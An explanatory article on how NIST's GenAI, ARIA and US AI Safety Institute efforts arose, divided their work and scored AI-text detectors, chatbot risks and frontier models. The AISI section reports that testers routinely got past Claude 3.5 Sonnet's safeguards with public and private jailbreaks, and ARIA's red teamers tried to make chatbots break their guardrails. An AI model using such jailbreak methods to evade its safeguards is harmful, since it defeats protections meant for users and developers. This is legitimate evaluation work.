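# How NIST GenAI related to the US AI Safety Institute and the ARIA program

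## How NIST came to have three efforts on generative AI, 2023 to May 2024

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. Between November 2023 and May 2024, it started three efforts to test generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was to evaluate the most advanced models, and had a consortium of outside organizations attached to it. GenAI tests systems that produce content and systems that try to detect AI-made content. ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, studies what happens when people use AI applications. GenAI and ARIA belonged to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), while AISI was a separate body within NIST. NIST started all three in response to the same presidential order, and expected GenAI and ARIA to supply AISI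 with evidence.

According to NIST, AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It now goes by CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### An agency that measures

NIST works out how to measure things and publishes methods, standards and guidance, which others may adopt. It cannot forbid a product or fine a company. Its main publication on AI before the order was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide to help organizations identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. NIST also ran a public working group on generative AI, which had more than 2,500 members by the spring of 2024.

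For decades, ITL has run open evaluations in fields such as biometrics, multimedia and information retrieval (the science behind search engines), according to NIST's frequently asked questions about ARIA (NIST, 2024). NIST sets a task, gives every team the same data, and scores all submissions the same way. Any team that can follow the rules may submit a system. NIST publishes the results and typically ends the cycle with a workshop for participants, who can then fix problems and submit again. Teams in ARIA may choose to remain anonymous, in which case NIST publishes their scores without their names.

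Owners decide which of their systems NIST tests in these evaluations. This keeps NIST neutral and makes companies more willing to take part. It also means the results cover only volunteered systems, since a company can decline to submit one it doesn't want outsiders to examine.

A good score is not a certificate either. In slides for a July 2024 webinar, NIST (2024) described ARIA as a research exercise "not designed" for certification or oversight. Answering questions from GenAI participants, NIST (2024) likewise said that it could not endorse any team, and that teams publishing their results must not imply that it had.

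### What the executive order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump later revoked it. Section 4.1(a) of the order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to complete a list of tasks through NIST's director. Two of the tasks were to write companion documents on generative AI, one for the Risk Management Framework and one for NIST's framework on secure software development. The rest concerned testing. A separate section dealt with synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered.

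| Section of the order | Task | NIST's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | An initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on harmful ones, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity | GenAI and ARIA |
| 4.1(a)(ii) and (ii)(A) | Guidelines for red teaming, and for managing the safety of "dual-use foundation models" | AISI's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024) |
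| 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Test environments, in coordination with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation | Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system (July 2024) |
| 4.5(a) | A report, within 240 days, on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content | The draft *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (April 2024), alongside a separate report for the White House |

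In the table, red teaming means testing in which people deliberately try to make a system break its rules. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

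The responses did not match the tasks as closely as the table suggests. NIST's public list of its work under the order had a single heading for the benchmark, red-teaming and test-environment tasks, with GenAI, ARIA, Dioptra and AISI's draft all listed under it. NIST was more exact in ARIA's frequently asked questions, where it described the program as one of several evaluation initiatives that "partially" address section 4.1(a)(i)(C). ARIA was also meant to build a testing environment, so it arguably belongs in the third row as well.

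GenAI's listing under section 4.1 is the odder of the two, because its subject is telling AI-made content from human-made content, not cybersecurity or biosecurity. That subject fits better under section 4.5, where Biden asked for an account of the tools for detecting synthetic content and for testing detection software. But section 4.5 called for a report and later guidance, while a running series of tests is much closer to the "initiative" in section 4.1, which is probably why NIST listed GenAI there. As a result, neither of the two programs listed under the benchmark task concentrated on the dangerous capabilities that the task singled out, and that work fell mostly to AISI.

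Section 4.2 of the order came close to giving NIST's guidance legal force. It told Commerce to require developers of potential dual-use models to report the results of red teaming that followed NIST's guidelines. Until NIST had written those guidelines, companies were to report any tests they had run on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and models that copy themselves. For the time being, the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The legal duty to report came from the Defense Production Act, and NIST's role was to write the guidelines.

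### Five announcements in seven months

AISI came first. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on November 1, 2023, two days after the order, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported. She was speaking at the US Embassy in London, according to the White House transcript. Section 4.1 had given work to NIST without calling for a new institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, said AISI would support the department's duties under the order and lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models".

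The rest of AISI's founding brief was much broader. The institute was also to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could evaluate new risks and address "known impacts". This overlapped with work that GenAI and ARIA would take up six months later. A simple reading of the overlap is that in November 2023 AISI was the label for nearly everything the order had given NIST to do, and that NIST divided the work afterwards. On that reading, the later programs need not be seen as duplicates or rivals of AISI.

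NIST built the institute partly with people it already worked with. It put out a call for consortium members on November 2, the day after Harris's speech. On November 17 it held an AISI workshop at the Commerce Department. In remarks published by NIST (2023), a speaker there thanked the audience for their help with the Risk Management Framework and the working group on generative AI.

On February 8, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members: AI developers, large companies and startups, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. NIST placed it under AISI and had it help with several of the order's tasks, including guidelines for red teaming, capability evaluations, and watermarking (embedding a hidden, hard-to-remove signal in AI output). The U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members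 by the order's first anniversary. The consortium provided expertise and potential testers, but it had no testing program of its own like GenAI or ARIA.

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced GenAI on April 29, 2024, shortly after the order's 180-day mark, along with four draft publications, including the one on synthetic content. *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order* described GenAI as a series of challenge problems to measure what generative AI can and cannot do. One goal was to help people determine whether a human or an AI had produced a text, image, video or recording.

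NIST planned GenAI as an umbrella for many evaluations, starting with a text pilot and later covering images, audio, video and computer code. Each evaluation would involve generators, which are systems that produce content meant to pass as human work, and discriminators, which are systems that judge whether AI made it. The evaluations would get harder in stages. The pilot would test whether content could pass as human-made, the next stage would also test whether it was believable, and a later stage might test whether it was true. NIST had modest aims for the pilot, which was mainly meant to get the evaluation process working.

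Three weeks later, on May 21, Raimondo released a strategic vision for AISI as the AI Seoul Summit began. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gives its two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The strategy was meant to address the lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models and the immature methods for testing them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's longer release under the same title, AISI planned to test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks", write guidelines on evaluation and on reducing risk, and carry out technical research. Neither release mentions synthetic content, which had been in AISI's brief in November. The omission is weak evidence that AISI had dropped the subject, but advanced models had clearly moved to the center of its work.

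NIST launched ARIA, the last of the three, on May 28. In its announcement, NIST said the program was meant to help organizations and individuals judge whether an AI system would be valid, reliable, safe, secure, private and fair once in use. Reva Schwartz, who led the program, said that measuring impacts was "about more than how well a model functions in a laboratory setting". ARIA also gave NIST a way to put its Risk Management Framework into practice. The program was to develop methods and metrics for measuring risks and impacts, as the framework recommends.

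The case for a separate program was that the usual tests don't show how ordinary people use AI systems. Benchmarks, which compare a model's answers with known correct ones, are cheap to repeat on a large scale, but *AI Evaluations* (2024), a NIST overview of ARIA, calls fixed test sets "loose proxies" for the way people behave with a live system. Red teaming can show that a chatbot will produce something harmful if a determined person pushes it, but not whether ordinary users ever run into that behavior or what they do next if they do. ARIA would therefore add field testing to these two methods, with ordinary users trying a system in realistic tasks. NIST thought that such tests might need several thousand participants.

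ARIA began with large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, but unlike GenAI, it was not meant to cover only generative AI. Later rounds might include recommender systems or decision-support tools.

At the launches, officials said that GenAI's efforts would "help inform" AISI's work and that ARIA's results would support the institute's testing. NIST also suggested that the consortium might eventually help run ARIA-style evaluations on a larger scale. But neither launch announcement explained how results would reach AISI or what the institute would do with them.

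### Three questions

The efforts are easier to tell apart by what each was trying to find out than by their official descriptions, which all speak of safe and trustworthy AI:

- GenAI: did AI make this content?
- ARIA: what happens when people use this system?
- AISI: can this advanced model do serious harm?

A chatbot that answers questions about medicines illustrates how the three efforts differ. GenAI needs only a few paragraphs of the chatbot's output, mixed with paragraphs by human writers, to test whether a detector can tell them apart. Nobody needs to know who reads the text or why. The text alone is nearly useless for ARIA, because the same answer might reassure one patient and lead another to stop taking a drug, so its evaluators need the whole application and people to use it. The patients hardly matter for AISI's evaluation, which examines whether the underlying model could give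 a person with bad intentions real help in, say, making a poison.

A good result on one of the three questions is weak evidence about the other two. For example, a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still give ordinary users confident, wrong advice about doses. A model that writes prose no detector catches could also be no help to someone making a weapon. The weak link between the results is a reasonable argument for having more than one program.

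The questions don't divide the work perfectly. ARIA included red teaming, which was also central to AISI's work. Watermarking fit the division even less well. Looking for a watermark is a natural way to check whether AI made a picture, but NIST assigned watermarking to AISI's consortium in February 2024 and, that June, listed it as outside GenAI's scope for the time being.

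## How the work was divided and shared in 2024

In October 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, showed the agency's advisory committee a chart of NIST's AI work. The chart, in Locascio's *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (2024), has three pillars: the NIST AI Innovation Lab, AISI, and AI in measurement science and services. The third is NIST's own use of AI, in areas such as manufacturing and materials research, and has little to do with testing AI products.

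The Innovation Lab grouped existing programs. In a September 2024 fact sheet, NIST (2024) placed it inside ITL and listed GenAI, ARIA and the Risk Management Framework among the lab's programs. The fact sheet listed AISI and the consortium separately.

Locascio gave the Lab two goals: to help the AI community test AI in ways that would make the technology work better and deserve more trust, and to develop measurement science that speeds up innovation. AISI's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, address the risks of advanced AI systems, and develop tests and guidelines for building AI safely. Both bodies would develop tests, but the Lab's were for everyone and for AI of any kind, while AISI would itself evaluate "highly capable" models. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented its plan alongside Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*. The plan put threats to national security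 first.

### Open submission and negotiated access

The Lab and AISI differed most in how they obtained systems to test. GenAI and ARIA kept to ITL's practice of open submission, so an ITL researcher couldn't simply enter a popular chatbot in ARIA. In ARIA's frequently asked questions, NIST also ruled out product testing.

All participants accepted the same terms. GenAI was open to any legally registered organization, American or foreign, and NIST refused to change the data agreement that generator teams had to sign. ARIA also required documents describing each system's guardrails and how its owner governed it.

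By early September 2024, the US AISI had memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), these gave it access to both companies' new models before and after release, so that it could assess the models' capabilities and risks and work on ways to reduce those risks. The US AISI also planned to work with the UK's AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback.

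| | GenAI and ARIA | AISI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Any team that accepted the rules | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| What NIST could test | Whatever the owner submitted | New models, before and after release |
| Terms | The same for every team | A memorandum of understanding |
| What happened to results | NIST published them, with or without team names | AISI planned to give the developer feedback |

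Open submission allowed fair comparisons but left out any system whose owner didn't submit it. The agreements let AISI look for dangerous abilities while a developer could still fix them, but they covered only companies willing to sign and left the decision to release a model with the company. According to NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024), Kelly told the committee that AISI planned to ensure that nobody deployed frontier models, the most advanced ones, with dangerous capabilities. But AISI was part of an agency that doesn't regulate, so it could only test a model, report what it found and try to persuade the developer.

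That October, the government gave AISI 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release, a target that depended on this cooperation. The target came from a new National Security Memorandum on AI, which, as Locascio told the committee, made AISI the main government contact for companies on testing frontier models. The memorandum also directed AISI to coordinate classified testing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with other agencies, which would be hard to do in an open contest.

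AISI and the ITL programs also differed in how they would handle a bad result. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* states that the agency doesn't set thresholds for its evaluations or recommend one technique over another. AISI planned to tell developers where a model might need further safeguards, which requires judging how much risk is too much. This is arguably the best practical reason for keeping AISI separate from the ITL programs, because an office that privately advises a few companies about unreleased models would find it harder to serve as a neutral evaluator for everyone else.

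### Leaders in common, researchers apart

The people involved were less neatly divided than the chart suggests. The clearest case is Elham Tabassi, who had senior roles on both sides within four months. In February 2024, Locascio announced that Kelly would run AISI and that Tabassi would be its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting* (2024). In June, in a joint session with Kelly, Tabassi presented the AI Innovation Lab, including GenAI and ARIA, to the same committee. The slides listed her as Chief AI Advisor and didn't mention the AISI post, so it is unclear whether she still held it.

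Mark Przybocki linked the two ITL programs. He was chief of the Information Access Division, which housed GenAI. NIST listed him first among GenAI's advisers in its slides for the program's July 2024 webinar. He also spoke for ARIA, explaining its choice of large language models and its metrics in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

Below that level, the two programs had separate teams. Tabassi listed twelve people for ARIA in June 2024 and six for GenAI, and no name is on both lists:

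- ARIA: Reva Schwartz led a team of Jonathan Fiscus, Kristen Greene, Craig Greenberg, Afzal Godil, Kyra Yee, Razvan Amironesei, Theodore Jensen, Rumman Chowdhury, Gabriella Waters, Patrick Hall and Shomik Jain.
- GenAI: Yooyoung Lee led a team of George Awad, Kay Peterson, Peter Fontana, Lowen DiPaula and Seungmin Seo.

Other documents from that summer fit the same pattern. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), ARIA's draft test plan, has ten authors, all of whom were on Schwartz's list. By July, GenAI had added a statistician, Hari Iyer, and a research engineer, Lukas Diduch, neither of whom was on ARIA's list. The lists can't rule out informal help, since people can help a neighboring team without appearing on its slides.

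NIST hosted the GenAI and ARIA pages on the same website. It also put ARIA on the agenda of GenAI's webinar and listed contact details for both programs on the closing slide. The arrangement resembled two research groups in one university department, with the same head and web server but different staff.

### A consortium for both sides

The consortium was named for AISI but also served the Innovation Lab. More than 600 organizations had sent letters of interest, and Jake Taylor, a longtime NIST staff member, led its setup. Tabassi presented it in the Lab's half of the June session, and Kelly then presented it as support for AISI. According to the minutes, Kelly said that both bodies would use it and that its working groups had already given useful feedback on several of the executive order's tasks.

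There were five of these groups at the start, covering synthetic content, red teaming, capability evaluations, safety and security, and generative AI risk management. Their subjects overlapped with the work of all three efforts. GenAI worked on synthetic content, AISI was mainly interested in capability evaluations, and both AISI and ARIA did red teaming. The risk management group was closest to the Lab's framework. No group covered field testing, although it was the part of ARIA that needed the most people.

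### Synthetic content, where the work overlapped

AISI's strategy announcements in May 2024 did not mention synthetic content, but the plan that Kelly showed the committee in June included guidance on detecting it. According to the minutes, she said that AISI would release this guidance together with the Innovation Lab. On an AISI web page that October, NIST (2024) invited researchers to suggest risks to study and better techniques for dealing with them. GenAI and the consortium were also working on synthetic content at the time, GenAI by testing detectors and the consortium through its working group.

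The main product was NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), known as AI 100-4 and published in final form that November. Its title page lists the Department of Commerce and NIST, with the names of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Locascio, but not AISI or the Innovation Lab. *United States*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, nevertheless described AI 100-4 as the first synthetic content guidance from AISI, which had announced the release on November 20.

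NIST's two publication records for the report list different authors. One lists Bilva Chandra, Jesse Dunietz and Kathleen Roberts. The other adds Lee, Fontana and Awad, all from the GenAI team. In the report, NIST thanked ten people for comments and contributions, including all six listed authors, along with Tabassi, Przybocki and Amironesei of the ARIA team. Roberts had kept NIST on schedule with the executive order's tasks, and Locascio had credited her in February as one of the staff behind AISI.

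AI 100-4 was probably a NIST report that AISI announced and GenAI's researchers contributed to. Given the two author lists, it is unclear how much of it they wrote. Lee, Awad and Fontana of GenAI and Amironesei of ARIA all contributed to the report, so the two teams' work was not entirely separate, even though none of the four belonged to both programs.

GenAI covered only detection, one of the many subjects in NIST's report AI 100-4. The report also covered watermarks, records of a file's origin, labels for readers and ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children. It reviewed existing methods, while GenAI was meant to produce new data on how well some of them worked.

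The chapter on testing detectors describes almost the same kind of experiment that GenAI was running. An evaluator collects human-made and AI-made items, has the detector score each one, and compares the scores with the right answers. A detector often does best on output from the AI systems it trained on and may do worse on output from a new system, so NIST advised testing detectors on material from unfamiliar systems. GenAI could supply such material because its generator teams kept producing new content for the discriminators to judge.

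Yet neither that chapter nor the appendix on testing mentions GenAI. The list of acronyms includes a Defense Department program on detecting manipulated media but not GenAI. The omission is odd, since GenAI's lead contributed to the report.

One measure in the GenAI pilot allowed a much higher rate of false alarms than an example in AI 100-4. A detector that wrongly flags human work can do serious damage, and NIST noted that students had faced false accusations of cheating because of such tools. Some researchers therefore fix a very low rate of false alarms and then measure how much AI content the detector still catches. AI 100-4 gives the example of 0.01%, or one human-made item in 10,000. The pilot measure used the same method with the rate set at 10%, according to NIST's webinar slides. At that rate, a teacher checking 100 honest essays would wrongly suspect about ten students. That may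 be reasonable for comparing early systems, but a good score would be weak evidence that a school could safely use the detector.

### The promised flow of results

At the launches, NIST promised that both ITL programs would inform AISI's work, but it described a possible role for the consortium only in ARIA. It wrote that the consortium "may assist" with larger ARIA-style tests, though the consortium had no working group for this. NIST expected GenAI's findings to feed into standards, best practices and risk assessment, but it didn't give the consortium a part in running GenAI's tests.

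All of these statements describe results going to AISI. None commits AISI to share anything with GenAI or ARIA, even though its early look at new models could have shown both programs what to prepare for. Confidentiality may be part of the reason. GenAI and ARIA publish their results, so AISI could read them without any special arrangement. It is much harder for AISI to share findings about a company's unreleased model with an open program that includes that company's competitors.

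### Money and the question of duplication

The efforts also depended on a tight budget, which gave NIST a reason to avoid paying for the same work twice. Congress had cut NIST's main research account by $33 million for 2024, and NIST moved $10 million out of it to launch AISI, according to the June minutes. The minutes have no figures for GenAI or ARIA, so they don't show whether either lost money. For 2025, the White House requested $41.7 million more for AISI and for building on the executive order.

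In June, the advisory committee discussed overlap with other organizations' work, but not overlap among the programs themselves. Locascio said NIST was committed to avoiding duplication and kept in touch with other agencies. Kelly said AISI should build on Singapore's work on authenticating content and Canada's on reducing risk, so that countries didn't all repeat the same research. The committee came closest to discussing the boundary between the Lab and AISI when it talked about how general AI safety work differed from national security work.

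In October, with the three-pillar chart in front of them, the members discussed more formal coordination with other agencies and how to keep NIST from becoming a regulator. They also raised the need for NIST's leaders to keep a "left-to-right view on AI activities", according to NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, October 29, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024). That suggests some concern about whether anyone was looking across all the pillars. Neither set of minutes includes a question about overlap among GenAI, ARIA and AISI, but a member may have asked one, because the minutes only list topics.

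## What each effort tested and found

GenAI, ARIA and AISI all began testing in 2024, and GenAI's last round ended in January 2025. Their reports came out between November 2024 and November 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are now of interest mainly for the methods behind them.

### The GenAI pilot

The pilot was a contest over summaries of news articles. NIST gave each generator team a set of topics, with about 25 articles on each. The team's system had to write a summary of up to 250 words that could pass as human work. Discriminator teams then received a mix of AI and human summaries, without the articles, and their detectors scored each summary from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning AI was more likely to have written it.

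For the first round, NIST made the AI summaries with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It began using the generator teams' summaries in the second round. Teams could see their results and adjust their systems between rounds. This was meant to imitate what *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) calls a "cat-and-mouse game" between the makers of generators and detectors.

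| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector teams | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Detector submissions | 50 | 137 | 161, including one by NIST |
| AI summaries | 64 | 430 | 1,503 |
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |

The pilot had 172 registrations, but only six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part. Three of the generator teams dropped out after their first round.

Iyer and colleagues gave two reasons for testing generators. They wanted to help people judge how far to trust AI with writing that humans usually do, and to protect national security and public safety, since adversaries could use systems that defeat detectors. The second reason is the closest GenAI came to AISI's concerns, although the pilot used ordinary news summaries.

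### Scoring a detector

NIST's main measure was AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI summary higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score human summaries higher than AI ones.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a perfect AUC even if all its scores are close to zero. NIST therefore also used the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between a detector's score and the right answer (1 for AI, 0 for human). NIST calculated it separately for AI summaries (BrierT) and human summaries (BrierN). Both range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

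Suppose that two detectors each judge two AI summaries and two human ones:

| | Scores for AI summaries | Scores for human summaries | AUC | BrierT | BrierN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Detector B | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 1 | 0.565 | 0.005 |

There are four ways to pair an AI summary with a human one. Detector A scores the AI summary higher in three of them, so its AUC is 0.75. Detector B does so in all four, but a teacher who treated any score above 0.5 as a sign of AI would catch neither AI summary. Its errors on those two summaries are 0.7 and 0.8, so its BrierT, the average of their squares, is 0.565. A detector that answered 0.5 every time would get 0.25 on both Brier scores. Iyer and colleagues also used 0.25 as their cutoff for poor calibration, meaning scores that users can't take literally.

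### What the detectors caught and missed

In the first round, AUC ranged from about 0.4 to 1. One submission from an academic team perfectly separated GPT-4's summaries from the human ones, while another from the same team gave scores of almost zero to both GPT-3.5's summaries and the human ones.

GPT-4's summaries were no harder to detect than GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model. The difference in AUC across all 50 submissions was not statistically significant. The twelve submissions that Iyer and colleagues list as doing well against GPT-3.5 all did slightly better against GPT-4.

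By the third round, some generators could fool most detectors, and a few detectors could catch almost all generators. One company entered a single detector, which had an AUC of about 0.997 against 26 of the roughly 50 sets of AI summaries and made very few errors on human ones. Iyer and colleagues also list 27 detector-generator pairings in which the detector did no better than chance and gave the AI summaries scores close to zero. Fourteen of the 27 involved the academic team that had mixed results in round 1, which made only seven submissions in round 3. The list is therefore at least as much evidence of a few bad detectors as of effective generators.

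Another company's detector had an AUC of 0.997 against seven sets of summaries submitted by one generator team, but 0.497, about the level of chance, against two other sets from the same team. The results differed because the detector gave the summaries in the first seven sets scores of almost exactly 1 and those in the other two almost exactly 0, as the Brier scores show.

Detectors improved over the three rounds. In *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, Lee and Iyer (2025) counted a detector as winning a match against a generator if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT was below 0.25. Detectors won 52% of matches in round 1, 56% in round 2 and 76% in round 3.

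That trend may be misleading because the test sets changed between rounds and the analysis pooled submissions, which gave more weight to teams that entered many times. One company made 92 of the 161 submissions in round 3. Weak teams dropping out is a less convincing explanation for the trend, because at least two of the teams that left had done well in round 1.

The definition of a win also leaves out BrierN. A detector that scored every AI summary 0.95 and every human summary 0.9 would win every match, even though a user with a cutoff of 0.5 would accuse every human writer of using AI. The win rate therefore doesn't show how often a detector would lead to false accusations, the danger that NIST had stressed in its report on synthetic content.

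The pilot covered only news summaries, and only text written entirely by AI or entirely by a human. It left out the common case of human drafts polished by a chatbot. Lee and Iyer cautioned that the results would not necessarily apply to real use, and they didn't estimate the uncertainty in their figures. They also wanted more developers of frontier models to take part. Some submissions didn't look genuine, including one that gave every summary a score of 1.

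### ARIA's first seven applications

Five organizations submitted seven applications to ARIA's pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications were chatbots for three everyday scenarios. In the pilot plan, Schwartz and colleagues had chosen each scenario as a safe substitute for a more serious risk:

- TV Spoilers: the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away later episodes. This stood in for keeping dangerous information, such as details about biological materials, from people who might misuse it.
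- Meal Planner: the chatbot had to fit meals to a person's diet, allergies and tastes. The risk behind it was AI that works worse for some groups of people than for others.
- Pathfinder: the chatbot had to plan trips using correct facts. This stood in for false information stated with confidence.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. One of these, model testing, used fixed prompts. The full pilot report (NIST, 2025) lists three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. One television prompt was a request for information about the plot of *Friends* without spoilers beyond a certain episode.

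Red teamers might try, for example, to get a chatbot to give directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an online exercise that opened some of this red teaming to any adult living in the United States. Field testers used the chatbots to plan their own meals, trips and viewing. They then filled in a questionnaire that included how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

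Seven annotators labeled 508 of the resulting dialogues. They judged, among other things, whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail, either by revealing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information, such as by refusing to discuss *Friends* at all. NIST reported calibrated and uncalibrated annotations separately. Violations made up 18% of the clear yes-or-no answers in the calibrated set (49 of 267) and 29% in the uncalibrated set (185 of 630). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the chatbots would fail in ordinary use, since red teamers were trying to cause failures.

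The television scenario is a rather weak substitute for the danger it represents. Developers train chatbots to refuse help with weapons, but few have reason to train them to withhold spoilers. A chatbot could therefore reveal spoilers and still refuse dangerous requests, or do the reverse. The scenario is more useful for developing a method, because anyone can tell whether the chatbot revealed a spoiler, and a spoiler hurts nobody.

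### How CoRIx turns ratings into a score

ARIA combined its ratings into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The pilot covered only the risk that an application would not be valid and reliable, meaning that it would fail to do its job or do it inconsistently.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRIx as a tree with individual answers at the bottom, where each higher level summarizes the one below it. NIST mostly summarized with the mean, but used the median for some field-testing ratings and the maximum at the top.

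For the travel application, for example, the annotators' ratings in red teaming came to 3.52 and the red teamers' own ratings to 2.24, for a mean of 2.88. In field testing, the corresponding figures were 3.06 and 1.67, for a mean of about 2.36. Model testing had only annotators' ratings, at 0.72. The overall score is the highest of the three results, 2.88.

| | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
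| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall CoRIx score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparisons between the columns are "not meaningful" because each column covers a different application doing a different task. The scores also have no measure of uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues say nobody should use them to rank models. The table therefore doesn't show that the meal planner was riskier than the travel planner.

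A different kind of testing produced the highest score for each application: red teaming for travel, field testing for television and model testing for meals. This gives some support to ARIA's case for using all three, since leaving out any one of them would have lowered an overall score. But the differences may partly be noise, because the user ratings came from just 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. NIST had always planned a small pilot, and it thought full-scale field tests might need several thousand people.

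Taking the maximum keeps one bad result from being averaged out, but it also means a few ratings can decide the overall score. The meal planner's 6.30 came from scripted prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues note that the high ratings behind that score came from small samples.

Field testers themselves rated the meal planner only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may have struggled with single scripted prompts, or the prompts may have been unlike real use. The first possibility would be the most worrying for a meal planner, because a user with an allergy might not notice an unsafe ingredient.

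The choice between mean and median also affected the scores. For the television application, the field testers' ratings on five questions were 5, 5, 5, 1.67 and 0. NIST used the median, 5. If it had used the mean, 3.33, the field-testing score would have been about 3.46 instead of 4.29, and the overall score would have been 3.55, the red-teaming score.

### AISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US AISI and its British counterpart, the UK AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published that November, covers four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. For comparison, they tested the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and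 two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers gave it a task and software tools inside an isolated environment. The model proposed a step, the test software carried it out and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. These tests measured what a model could get done, while GenAI judged only finished text and ARIA looked at conversations.

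In cybersecurity, the US AISI gave Claude 40 challenges. Claude solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference too small to mean much. In AI development, the task was to improve the quality or speed of other machine-learning models. On a scale where 100% is the greatest improvement humans had achieved, Claude averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%.

The biology test used multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of them. But with access to specialized software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings.

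In most cases, the US AISI got past the safeguards using publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The UK AISI, which also had private jailbreaks, could routinely get past the safeguards too. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models, and that companies may have other protections against misuse.

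The US AISI relied on public tests or public jailbreaks in all four areas, so outsiders could have run much the same tests once the model was released. The main benefit of AISI's special access was therefore that Anthropic had the results before the release. Public tests also have the known weakness that a model may have seen the questions during training. The UK AISI guarded against this in cybersecurity by including 32 private challenges among its 47.

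US AISI and UK AISI state that nobody should take the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or fit for release. The institutes had access to the model for only a short time, and users with more time would probably find better ways to use it and to get past its safeguards. The tests also cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so the model might have performed better with a larger budget.

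A month later, the US AISI and UK AISI published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. It reports that o1 solved 45% of the same number of public cybersecurity challenges, and that specialists from the National Security Agency and other federal agencies helped the US AISI with the testing.

### One chatbot, three tests

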